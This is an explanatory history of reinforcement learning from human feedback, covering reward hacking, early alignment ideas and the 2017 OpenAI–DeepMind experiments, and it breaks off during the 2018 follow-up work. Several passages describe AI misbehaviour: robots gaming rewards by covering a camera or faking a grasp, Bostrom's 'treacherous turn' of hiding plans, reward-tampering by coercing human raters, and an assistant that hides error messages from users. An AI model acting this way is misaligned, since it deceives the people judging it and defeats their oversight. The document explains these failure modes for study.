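# How AI safety teams developed learning from human feedback, and why it was called alignment research

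## The problem of telling a machine what you want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system to do something that nobody knows how to specify exactly. People compare two or more of the system's outputs and mark the best one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict which output people will pick, and the system then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Safety researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind built the modern version between 2017 and 2020. They presented it as a step towards safe AI. It also made AI models much more useful, and people in the field still disagree about which effect mattered more.

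### Rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the system receives an observation, such as a camera image, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The reward function is the rule that computes that number. A programmer usually writes it, and in a video game it can be the points scored. The programmer has to express everything they want from the system in this rule.

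Training produces a policy $\pi$, these days a neural network, that maps each observation $o_t$ to an action $a_t$. The reward function returns a reward $r_t$, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for a little less.

This works well for games, where the score and the task nearly coincide, but it is harder for most tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor directly measures whether the table is clean.

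### The robot and the camera

Suppose the table has ten crumbs on it, and the programmer has the robot lose one point per time step for every crumb its camera detects. The robot can wipe away one crumb per step, so nine are left in view after the first step, eight after the second, and so on. By cleaning the table this way, the robot loses 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 points. If it instead drops its cloth over the camera in the first step, the camera detects nothing from then on and the robot loses no points.

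This reward function therefore scores covering the camera 45 points higher than cleaning the table. The learning algorithm has no bug, and a better one would only find the trick sooner.

The programmer might try giving the robot one point for each crumb it wipes up instead. A robot that wipes up ten crumbs and stops gets ten points, while a robot that tips the crumbs back onto the table and wipes them up again gets points for as long as it runs. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the similar example of a vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping out its dirt container, and they remark that the requirement should have been a clean floor, not dirt collected. But the robot would still have to detect whether the floor is clean, so the problem with the camera returns.

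All of these are examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behavior that the designers did not want. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) traced it to several recurring causes. One is that a robot sees only part of the state of the world, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. A robot may use more bleach on days when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it might pour the bleach down the drain. They also gave two warnings that apply directly to RLHF. A neural network that has learned a reward may give absurdly high values to some odd inputs, and tampering with the reward process is especially worrying when a person is part of it, because the system then has an incentive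 to coerce that person.

Amodei and colleagues argued that the same few causes keep turning up in unrelated systems, so these mistakes can't be explained just by individual designers' carelessness. That seems a fair reason to study the mistakes together, but it doesn't show that they have a common solution. Amodei and colleagues called their own suggested remedies preliminary.

### What "safety" and "alignment" meant around 2015

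The people who first publicly raised the problem of wrong objectives were thinking of much more powerful machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to turn that wish into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. If the programmer settled for making people smile, a capable enough system might paralyze everyone's face into a grin because that would be more efficient than telling jokes. Forbidding the system to interfere with facial muscles wouldn't fix the goal, as IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains in a discussion of the example.

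Bostrom argued that a system clever enough to do this might also see that nobody meant it, but would do it anyway. He had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A system that understood its designers perfectly might even hide its plan until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". The robot is different mainly because someone can walk over and take its cloth away.

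Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a similar case to other computer scientists. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he complained that the field had worked on maximizing whatever objective it was given and had left the choice of objective to others. He also gave a technical reason to expect trouble, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. If a system optimizes over $n$ variables and its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the other $n-k$ to extreme values. If the reward counts only crumbs, for example, the wine glass on the table is one of those other variables.

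Researchers began to call the remedy "alignment", though they used the word in different ways. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reserved "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a "value alignment problem" that also applies to self-driving cars and personal assistants. They traced it to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that anyone building a machine they can't easily interrupt should first check that its built-in goal is the one they want. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, later gave a narrower definition in an interview with Daniel Filan. He said an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its users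 want, whether or not it succeeds. These uses share the idea of making an AI system pursue what people intend. "AI safety" was a looser term, which Amodei and colleagues defined as reducing the risk of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design.

### Turning the worry into experiments

*Concrete Problems*, published in June 2016 by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was an attempt to bring this discussion into ordinary machine-learning research. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier talk of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues did not argue against Bostrom's scenarios, but they thought researchers could do useful work without them.

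The older and newer camps told the same anecdote but responded to it very differently. An evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillating circuit, had produced a makeshift radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein took this to show that testing can't establish that a very capable system is safe, so the theory has to come first. Amodei and colleagues listed the circuit as a case of reward hacking and went on to propose experiments. It was one of their few real cases, along with game-playing programs that exploit glitches and advertising systems caught in feedback loops. Much of the rest was thought experiment, and Olah described the problems as "minor issues today".

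"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, three of which concern the reward: reward hacking, negative side effects and scalable oversight. Negative side effects arise when the reward leaves out things people care about. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, and adding a penalty for breaking vases would protect only vases. Scalable oversight is a problem when a good measure of success exists but takes too much time or effort to use often. For a robot that cleans an office, that measure might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. (The term later came to include tasks that people can't judge unaided, however long they look.) The other two problems concern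 the learning process. Safe exploration means avoiding dangerous actions while learning, such as putting a wet mop on an electrical outlet, and robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from those in training.

For scalable oversight, *Concrete Problems* suggested, among other ideas, collecting the hard-to-obtain reward on a few occasions, training a model to predict it, and using the predictions everywhere else. It proposed a simple test on Atari games in which the learner receives only a few direct reward signals. A year later, Christiano and Amodei, who had both co-written the paper, published experiments on Atari games with a learned reward.

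### Showing and judging

If people can't write the reward down, perhaps a machine can learn it from them, for example by observing what they do. Given some behavior, inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that the behavior maximizes. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, uses the example of driving, where a good driver constantly balances several considerations but would struggle to say how much weight each one gets. Russell favored this approach. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can infer that the owner values coffee, and then help make it without treating coffee as a reward for itself.

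Inferring people's goals from their behavior is unreliable. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many different reward functions fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything fits any behavior. To narrow the choice, the standard method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so, but Russell described human beings as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed.

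Someone who performs a task perfectly can still teach it poorly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with a small game. A person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.52$, two paperclips are worth 1.04 to the person and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of $\theta$ can conclude only that it is above one half. It guesses 0.75 on average and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person had made one of each, those two items would have been worth slightly less, but the robot would have inferred $\theta = 0.5$ and made 50 of each. The researchers proposed treating the task as a cooperative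 game, in which the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn.

Learning from demonstrations still requires someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which a person may be unable to control well enough to demonstrate the task. They instead asked people to watch two of the system's own attempts and choose the better one. This only requires recognizing good behavior, which someone with no technical training can do.

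Judging takes a lot of attention. A comparison carries about one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows a whole sequence of good actions, and a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is more than anyone can watch. A reward model therefore learns from the comparisons people do make and supplies the reward for everything they don't watch. People still can't stop giving feedback too soon. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) reported that the system became prone to reward hacking when they did.

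The judge also has to be hard to fool. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only looked to the person watching as if it had a grip. This is the same problem as the covered camera, except that the faulty sensor is now a human being. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

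### From robots to text

The later work applied the same idea to language models. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text produces writing. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the text so far is its observation, and the next token is its action.

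Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building such a model. The network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing text. It can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may be another question rather than an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on a smaller set of example outputs, often written by people, which it learns to imitate. This is learning from demonstrations again, so someone has to be able to write a good answer, whereas comparisons only require someone to pick out the better one.

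Three projects carried the method from robots to text:

- **2017, OpenAI and DeepMind:** simulated robots and Atari games, trained on people's choices between short video clips.
- **2019, OpenAI:** the language model GPT-2, trained on people's choices between pieces of text.
- **2020, OpenAI:** language models that summarize Reddit posts, trained on people's choices between summaries.

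## How two safety teams came to work on human feedback

Paul Christiano argued for several years before the 2017 experiments that AI systems should learn from human judgment. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it towards the actions they rated highly. Other researchers were trying to write human values as a formula, or to define what it would mean for a machine to have a low impact on the world. Christiano later wrote that he already held his view in 2015, and his posts from around that time support this.

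### Rating actions instead of stating goals

Christiano called his first version an "approval-directed" agent. He described it in *Abstract approval-direction*, a post on Arbital, a website that hosted many early essays on alignment. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes $V(a)$, which is how good its human operator would consider the action upon reflection. The agent can't look up $V(a)$, so it has to predict the rating the operator would give after, say, a few hours of thought, and take the action with the highest expected rating.

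The main argument for this design is that mistakes are easier to correct. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide it from anyone who could correct it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. A system that acts on predicted approval has no such reason, provided its operator would disapprove of being deceived. Christiano expected that a bored operator who rated actions carelessly would end up with a system that did mediocre work, and that somebody would soon notice and fix the problem. Designers also have fewer decisions to make in advance, since the system can handle an unforeseen situation by predicting which actions the operator would approve of.

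The drawback is that people can only approve of what they can recognize as good. Christiano proposed starting with a weak system and an ordinary person, who would then use that system to help judge a stronger one. He acknowledged that this might not work, because consequences are hard to judge and a system could act against its operators too quickly for their ratings to correct it.

Ratings also have to reflect how bad a bad action is. In one of Christiano's examples, a system estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under it, and expects its operator to know whether the bridge will hold. If the operator rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the system drives. If the operator instead rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.995 in either case, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99,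 so the system takes the detour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to Christiano's optimism about robustness, according to a comment Christiano wrote on Arbital. His objection was about how a machine trained to predict a person would generalize from what it had learned, and it would apply even if human judgments cost nothing.

### Too expensive to try

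Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training AI on human evaluations was too expensive to be practical. They therefore took little interest in any deeper problems the method might have.

Dario Amodei said in episode #3 of Robert Wiblin's podcast (2017) that a system needs about 10 million time steps to learn some Atari games. If a person took three seconds to rate each step, the ratings would take 30 million seconds, or almost a year of nonstop work.

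The ratings would also be hard to reuse. In *Efficient feedback*, also on Arbital, Christiano explained this using the example of a system that answers questions. Such a system is usually trained to imitate a collection of human answers, and the same collection can train any number of later systems. But in imitation training, every answer unlike the human one counts as worthless, and the system learns to answer as a person would even when it could do better another way. For example, it might never learn to give an incomplete answer when it can't find a good one.

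Scoring the system's own answers avoids this, but the scores apply only to that system's answers at that stage of its training. As the system improves, it gives different answers, and somebody has to score those too.

Christiano's first suggestion was an "evaluator", in effect a reward model, that would learn at the same time as the system answering the questions. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several answers, but he saw an advantage in comparisons. People may want to judge a system more strictly as it improves, and absolute scores would then need constant adjustment, whereas "this answer is better than that one" would keep its meaning. He also suggested asking people only about the most informative cases and combining their feedback with unrated data, which is easier to get.

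This post already contains most of the 2017 method, including the learned judge, the parallel training and the preference for comparisons. Christiano wrote that the evaluator was in some sense a "very straightforward approach", but he suspected it would be hard to make it work well.

The claim that other researchers dismissed the idea as impractical rests on Christiano's memory, in an account he wrote years later while defending the work against critics. But he did see cost as the obstacle at the time, writing in the older post that the expense of human interaction was already holding up concrete research on controlling AI. The 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likewise calls it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward.

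Christiano had another reason to limit how much human feedback training required. In January 2017, while still at Berkeley, he gave a talk with slides titled *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017). He proposed taking whatever kind of AI system worked best and building an "aligned analog" of it, which would be nearly as efficient and would stay aligned as the underlying techniques improved. If the aligned version were much worse, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems would gain influence. By that standard, a training method that needed a year of one person's feedback would fail even if the resulting system behaved perfectly.

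For reinforcement learning, the slides describe a procedure for building up the reward function in stages. An expert first trains a weak agent, by demonstration or by feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions than the agent could find alone. The next agent learns from these decisions, and the procedure repeats. Christiano listed several unsolved problems, including how a person could train even the weaker agent, which would require robust learning and a way to learn from few human labels. The project he joined a few months later worked on that problem.

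### The safety team at OpenAI

OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory about a year and a half old, with roughly 55 staff. Amodei had arrived from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, around July 2016, just after *Concrete Problems* came out. Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017, according to Filan (2021), and then joined OpenAI full-time. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team was still only himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. This was probably Geoffrey Irving, who joined in the middle of that year and later led the work on language models. Tom Brown, another OpenAI researcher, also worked on the project, but he had moved to Google Brain by the time the conference version of the paper appeared.

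Christiano considered doing the first experiment without people. A program would compare the system's attempts using a rule the researchers had written, and they would see whether the system could learn the rule from a practical number of comparisons. Such synthetic feedback is easy to produce and would have tested much of the same method. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. This account comes only from Christiano, but it makes sense given the objection they faced, because anyone who doubted that people could supply enough feedback would learn little from watching a program supply it.

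Amodei told Wiblin that most people at OpenAI thought safety was worth considering, but that many doubted anyone could do concrete work on it yet. Their doubt was about safety research in general, while the one Christiano remembers was about the price of human judgments. Amodei said he was trying to change his colleagues' minds, first with *Concrete Problems* and then with the paper on human preferences.

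Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition before turning to safety, and he distrusted long chains of reasoning that nobody could test by experiment. His method was to pick a problem that powerful systems would probably have, find a version of it in current systems, and update the solution as the systems improved. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk with him that summer, records his view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve problems people have today.

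### The safety team at DeepMind

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, contributed Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and its co-founder Shane Legg. Legg seems to have been interested in safety before the company existed. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told Mounk that Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met at a safety lecture.

Leike started in theoretical research. He had been thinking about alignment since reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, according to a profile in TIME. He wrote his doctorate in Australia under Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical models of ideal intelligent agents, and then spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, to continue with theory. In episode *#23* of Wiblin and Harris's podcast (2018), he said he had since come to think that experiments were more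 valuable in this area, because fewer people had tried them and he found theoretical progress harder to make.

DeepMind's technical safety team was very small when Leike applied, and the company's three founders all interviewed him. Human feedback was only one of the team's subjects. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Oxford institute, had already worked with DeepMind on interruptibility, or how to build a system that people can stop without it learning to avoid being stopped. That December, Fortune (2017) described another DeepMind project, which dealt with two of the five problems from *Concrete Problems*, side effects and distributional shift, and with switching off dangerous systems.

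Leike said years later that he had gone into the joint project thinking they would probably fail to make the method work as well as it did in the time they had. Even after it worked, he described it to Wiblin and Harris as a small step in a direction few people had explored.

The two laboratories were competitors with similar research programmes centred on reinforcement learning. Wiblin summarized their reasons for cooperating: to share safety research and to avoid a race to deploy systems before anyone had shown them to be safe. Amodei said that his team spent a little of its time on how to get AI organizations to cooperate. Writing a joint paper gave the two laboratories some practice at that.

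### The announcement and its reception

DeepMind announced the work on June 12, 2017, and OpenAI on June 13, each as a result from its safety researchers. Leike and colleagues presented it as the first result of a continuing collaboration and argued that safety research should be open so that good practices would spread. OpenAI said the two organizations planned to keep working together on long-term safety. It ended its post by inviting readers to apply to its safety team, which then had two members.

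Journalists took up the safety framing. In *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, The Register called the simulated robot that had learned to do backflips "a bendy lamp post" and said the new algorithm kept humans "firmly in the loop". It added that harder tasks, such as cooking a meal or sending emails, would need more feedback, which could be expensive. Amodei answered that people might give richer feedback, for instance in words or by pointing at the part of the screen where the system did well. He said the results so far covered only very simple environments, but thought the approach could suit tasks whose goals are hard to put into numbers, such as driving, writing or technical support.

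Fortune went further and linked the method to Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that pursues making paperclips to disastrous extremes. Amodei's favourite headline about the backflipping robot, as he recalled it to Wiblin, was "Here's what this back flipping noodle can teach you about AI safety".

Some of Amodei's colleagues told him they now saw what concrete safety work could look like. Others said the work was ordinary machine learning and they couldn't see its connection to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Amodei granted that they might be right, since future systems could be so different that the work would have no bearing on their safety. He said he would be content with that, because it would mean nobody could have started any earlier.

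A reader who worked on the mathematics of decision theory raised a different complaint online. The reader was impressed, but found the paper full of "neural network black magic", meaning pages of settings that nobody had derived from first principles. Christiano replied that this mattered less if the goal was to take an AI that works and make it also do what people want, since the settings could be copied from the original. This was the "aligned analog" from his January slides. Amodei added that the researchers had deliberately built human feedback into a typical reinforcement learning system and changed little else, apart from giving it a stronger incentive to explore.

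## The 2017 experiment with robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used one well-known reinforcement learning algorithm for simulated robots and another for Atari games. Each algorithm got its rewards from a reward model that was still learning what people wanted, instead of from the simulator or the game.

### How the parts fit together

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator or game, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to get more predicted reward.
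2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from recordings of the policy and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its latest version supplies the reward for the policy.

The processes run at the same time, so the policy keeps practicing while the person is thinking, and its reward changes as new answers come in. A policy that has settled on one way of moving may not try anything else when the reward changes, so the researchers gave the robots the stronger incentive to explore that Amodei mentioned.

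Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. The instructions told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen". In a shooting game, for example, a clip of the AI hitting an enemy ship is better than a clip of the AI getting hit. They could also call a tie or answer that they couldn't tell, and the system discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

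### Turning choices into a reward

At each time step $t$, the reward model $\hat r$ takes an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$ and outputs a number. (For Atari it uses only the last four frames of the game.) Nobody tells the model what the numbers should be, because people only say which clip they prefer. Christiano and colleagues therefore needed a formula that connects rewards to choices. They added up the predicted rewards in each clip and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

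$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, since only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

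Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make its predictions fit the answers, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_i \big( y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons. For comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $y_i$ is their answer, recorded as 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and one half for a tie. In the example, the loss increases by $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person chooses the first clip and by 1.31 if they choose the second. In the second case, training shrinks or reverses the gap between the two totals.

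People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random, which turns the 73% into $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05$, or about 71%. The correction matters most when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, the original formula gives the higher one a 99.995% probability of being chosen, and a single wrong key press adds 10 to the loss. With the correction, the probability never goes above 95%, and a wrong key press adds at most 3.

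An answer doesn't show which moment in the clip was good. The model has to learn that from many comparisons, by finding what the preferred clips have in common. In videos that OpenAI published with the paper, a bar beside the game shows the predicted reward, which seems to track sensible things, such as the oxygen supply in the submarine game Seaquest.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the good and bad things that happen in it. A conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues doubted this, and suspected that people also care about where the clip is heading. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) later gave an example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash and scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher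 total because only the scrape loses points, but most people would prefer the second. When Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a simple grid-based task, a formula based on how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best possible ones predicted the choices better than the summed reward did.

The 2017 instructions may have reduced this problem by telling contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, as the formula assumes people do.

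### Choosing which clips to show

The system trained an ensemble, or group, of three reward models and averaged their outputs after putting them on a common scale. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, with some comparisons repeated and others left out. The models' outputs agree where the data clearly determine the reward and tend to differ elsewhere.

The researchers used disagreement among the models to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict which clip the person would prefer, and sent the person the pairs whose predictions varied most. For example, if the models all gave the first clip an 80% chance of being preferred in one pair, but 90%, 50% and 10% in another, the system would send the second pair.

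On some tasks, choosing the pairs the models disagreed about most gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation. Ideally, they wrote, the system would choose the pairs for which a human's answer would be most useful. The models can disagree about a pair even when the answer would not improve them.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered, because the reward model had to be reasonable from the start and still needed new comparisons as the policy learned to do new things. A quarter of all comparisons for the robots, and the first 500 for Atari, used clips of an untrained policy. After that, the rate of new comparisons gradually fell.

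### What the policies learned

The researchers used tasks that already had a reward, so that they could measure success, but hid that reward from the policy. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also stopped the simulator from ending an attempt when a robot fell over, because the ending would have hinted that falling is bad. For comparison, they trained some policies on the real reward and others on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always picked the clip with more real reward.

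The eight robotics tasks included balancing a pole and making several kinds of simulated robot run. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the real reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On one task, which used a robot called Ant, human answers were clearly better. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful to learn first.

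The Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and their answers usually worked about as well as synthetic answers, or slightly worse.

| Game | Result compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Matched or came close, even with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest | Came close with synthetic comparisons, but learned more slowly |
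| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot with synthetic comparisons, but never caught up |
| Qbert | Came close with synthetic comparisons; with human ones, never got past the first level |
| Enduro | Did better with human comparisons |

In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that steers at random almost never does, so the real score gives it nothing to learn from. People gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead. Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman, though a different standard algorithm had already achieved a comparable result from the score alone. They also wrote that the method failed to work at all on Breakout, but the paper reports scores of about 20, and 50 with enough comparisons.

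The algorithm had trouble learning Qbert from human comparisons. It learned the game from synthetic comparisons, so the problem was probably in people's judgments. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

The results for individual tasks deserve some caution. Each curve for human feedback shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback. Reinforcement learning also varies a lot from run to run. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system, describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) how settings that had trained a dot to move to the center of a square, one of the simplest tasks he could devise, worked only once in three more runs. The 2017 results are good evidence that a few thousand human comparisons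 can train a policy, since the method did so on most of fifteen tasks, but much weaker evidence that training on human feedback works better than training on the real reward in Ant or Enduro.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the real reward, although the comparisons contained no information that the real reward lacked. This surprised one of the conference reviewers. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gave credit to behavior that usually comes just before a reward, which makes learning easier. The reviewer found this unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The explanation is plausible, but the paper has no experiment that isolates the effect.

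### The backflip

The method was meant for tasks that have no reward function, and the researchers tested it on three. In the best known, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time. The training used 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Meanwhile, the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours.

OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The function multiplied the robot's speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on its height and a few other quantities. The resulting backflip was much less elegant.

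In the other two tasks, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300, though changes in the background sometimes disrupted this. The researchers gave the feedback for all three tasks themselves and judged the results by watching them. This is weaker evidence than a measured score, but a backflip is easy to recognize.

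### What it cost

Amodei had estimated that rating every step of an Atari game would take a person almost a year, while the 2017 system needed about five hours of a person's time. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 for a day of computing and about $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage. They argued that reducing the human feedback further would save little because the two costs were already similar.

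Christiano and colleagues give different figures in the paper's two abstracts for how much of the policy's behavior people had to judge. The figure is less than 1% in one version and about 0.1% in the conference version. For Atari, the settings in the paper imply 0.55%, because each comparison shows two clips of 25 time steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps.

The footnote gave the cost of only one run of a system that already worked. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing and took eight months instead of the three he had planned. Much of the delay had causes outside the project, but debugging also took far longer than writing the code. One fault in how his code scaled the rewards delayed him by a couple of months, because the reward model still predicted choices accurately while the policy learned nothing. OpenAI made this easier for others in August 2017 by publishing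 its own version, as described in its *Gathering human feedback*. The release included the web page for comparing clips and had fewer than 1,000 lines of code, excluding the reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Why the feedback had to continue

To see which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained again on synthetic comparisons. Clips were much more informative than single frames. People need a moment to understand what they are looking at, so judging a short clip takes hardly longer than judging one frame. Comparisons worked better than numerical scores on the robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varies widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

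The change that mattered most for safety was collecting all the comparisons at the start, which is called offline collection. It produced policies that performed badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern for as long as the game ran.

The likely reason is that early clips come from a policy that can barely play. They contain many missed balls and few good shots, so the reward model learns that missing is bad but learns little about winning. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no person has judged. The reward model still assigns them rewards, and Leike and colleagues explained that these can be too high. The policy then learns to seek out the situations that the model overrates.

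If people keep comparing clips during training, they soon see the endless rally next to a clip in which the policy wins a point. They pick the winning clip, and their choice helps correct the reward model's mistake. In the paper's words, human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". This is online collection, in which people keep correcting the reward model throughout training.

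### The hand that only appeared to grasp

A simulated hand held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. More feedback would not have corrected this, because the person saw the behavior many times and approved of it each time.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0. If a person sees the gripper in front of the object and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is holding the object, they will treat the pose as worth 0.8, and the reward model will learn that value from their choices. More comparisons will only reinforce the wrong value. OpenAI added lines that made depth easier to see, which worked because it changed what the person could observe.

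Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case. They assumed that people choose according to what they believe happened, and that the training algorithm treats those choices as if people had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm then learns how good the behavior looks. Lang and colleagues proved that, when the same events always look the same to the person, a policy that is best by this standard but not by the true one must make its results look better than they are, give up some real value to make a good impression, or both.

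Their example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error may assume the installation worked, so the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues also showed that training can sometimes recover the right reward if it accounts for what the person couldn't see. But this requires knowing what the person believes, and in some cases even that isn't enough.

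### Adding demonstrations in 2018

In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues from both laboratories returned to Atari in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. A policy that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth preferring, and a person making comparisons conveys only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

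To solve this problem, the researchers first trained the policy to imitate an expert game tester, who recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. The policy then trained for 50 million steps with rewards from a model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. In some runs the researchers generated extra comparisons automatically by marking clips of the expert as better than clips of the early policy. Most of the other comparisons were synthetic, though contractors supplied them in some runs. The researchers dropped the ensemble of reward models because choosing clips on which the models disagreed had worked no better than choosing clips at random.

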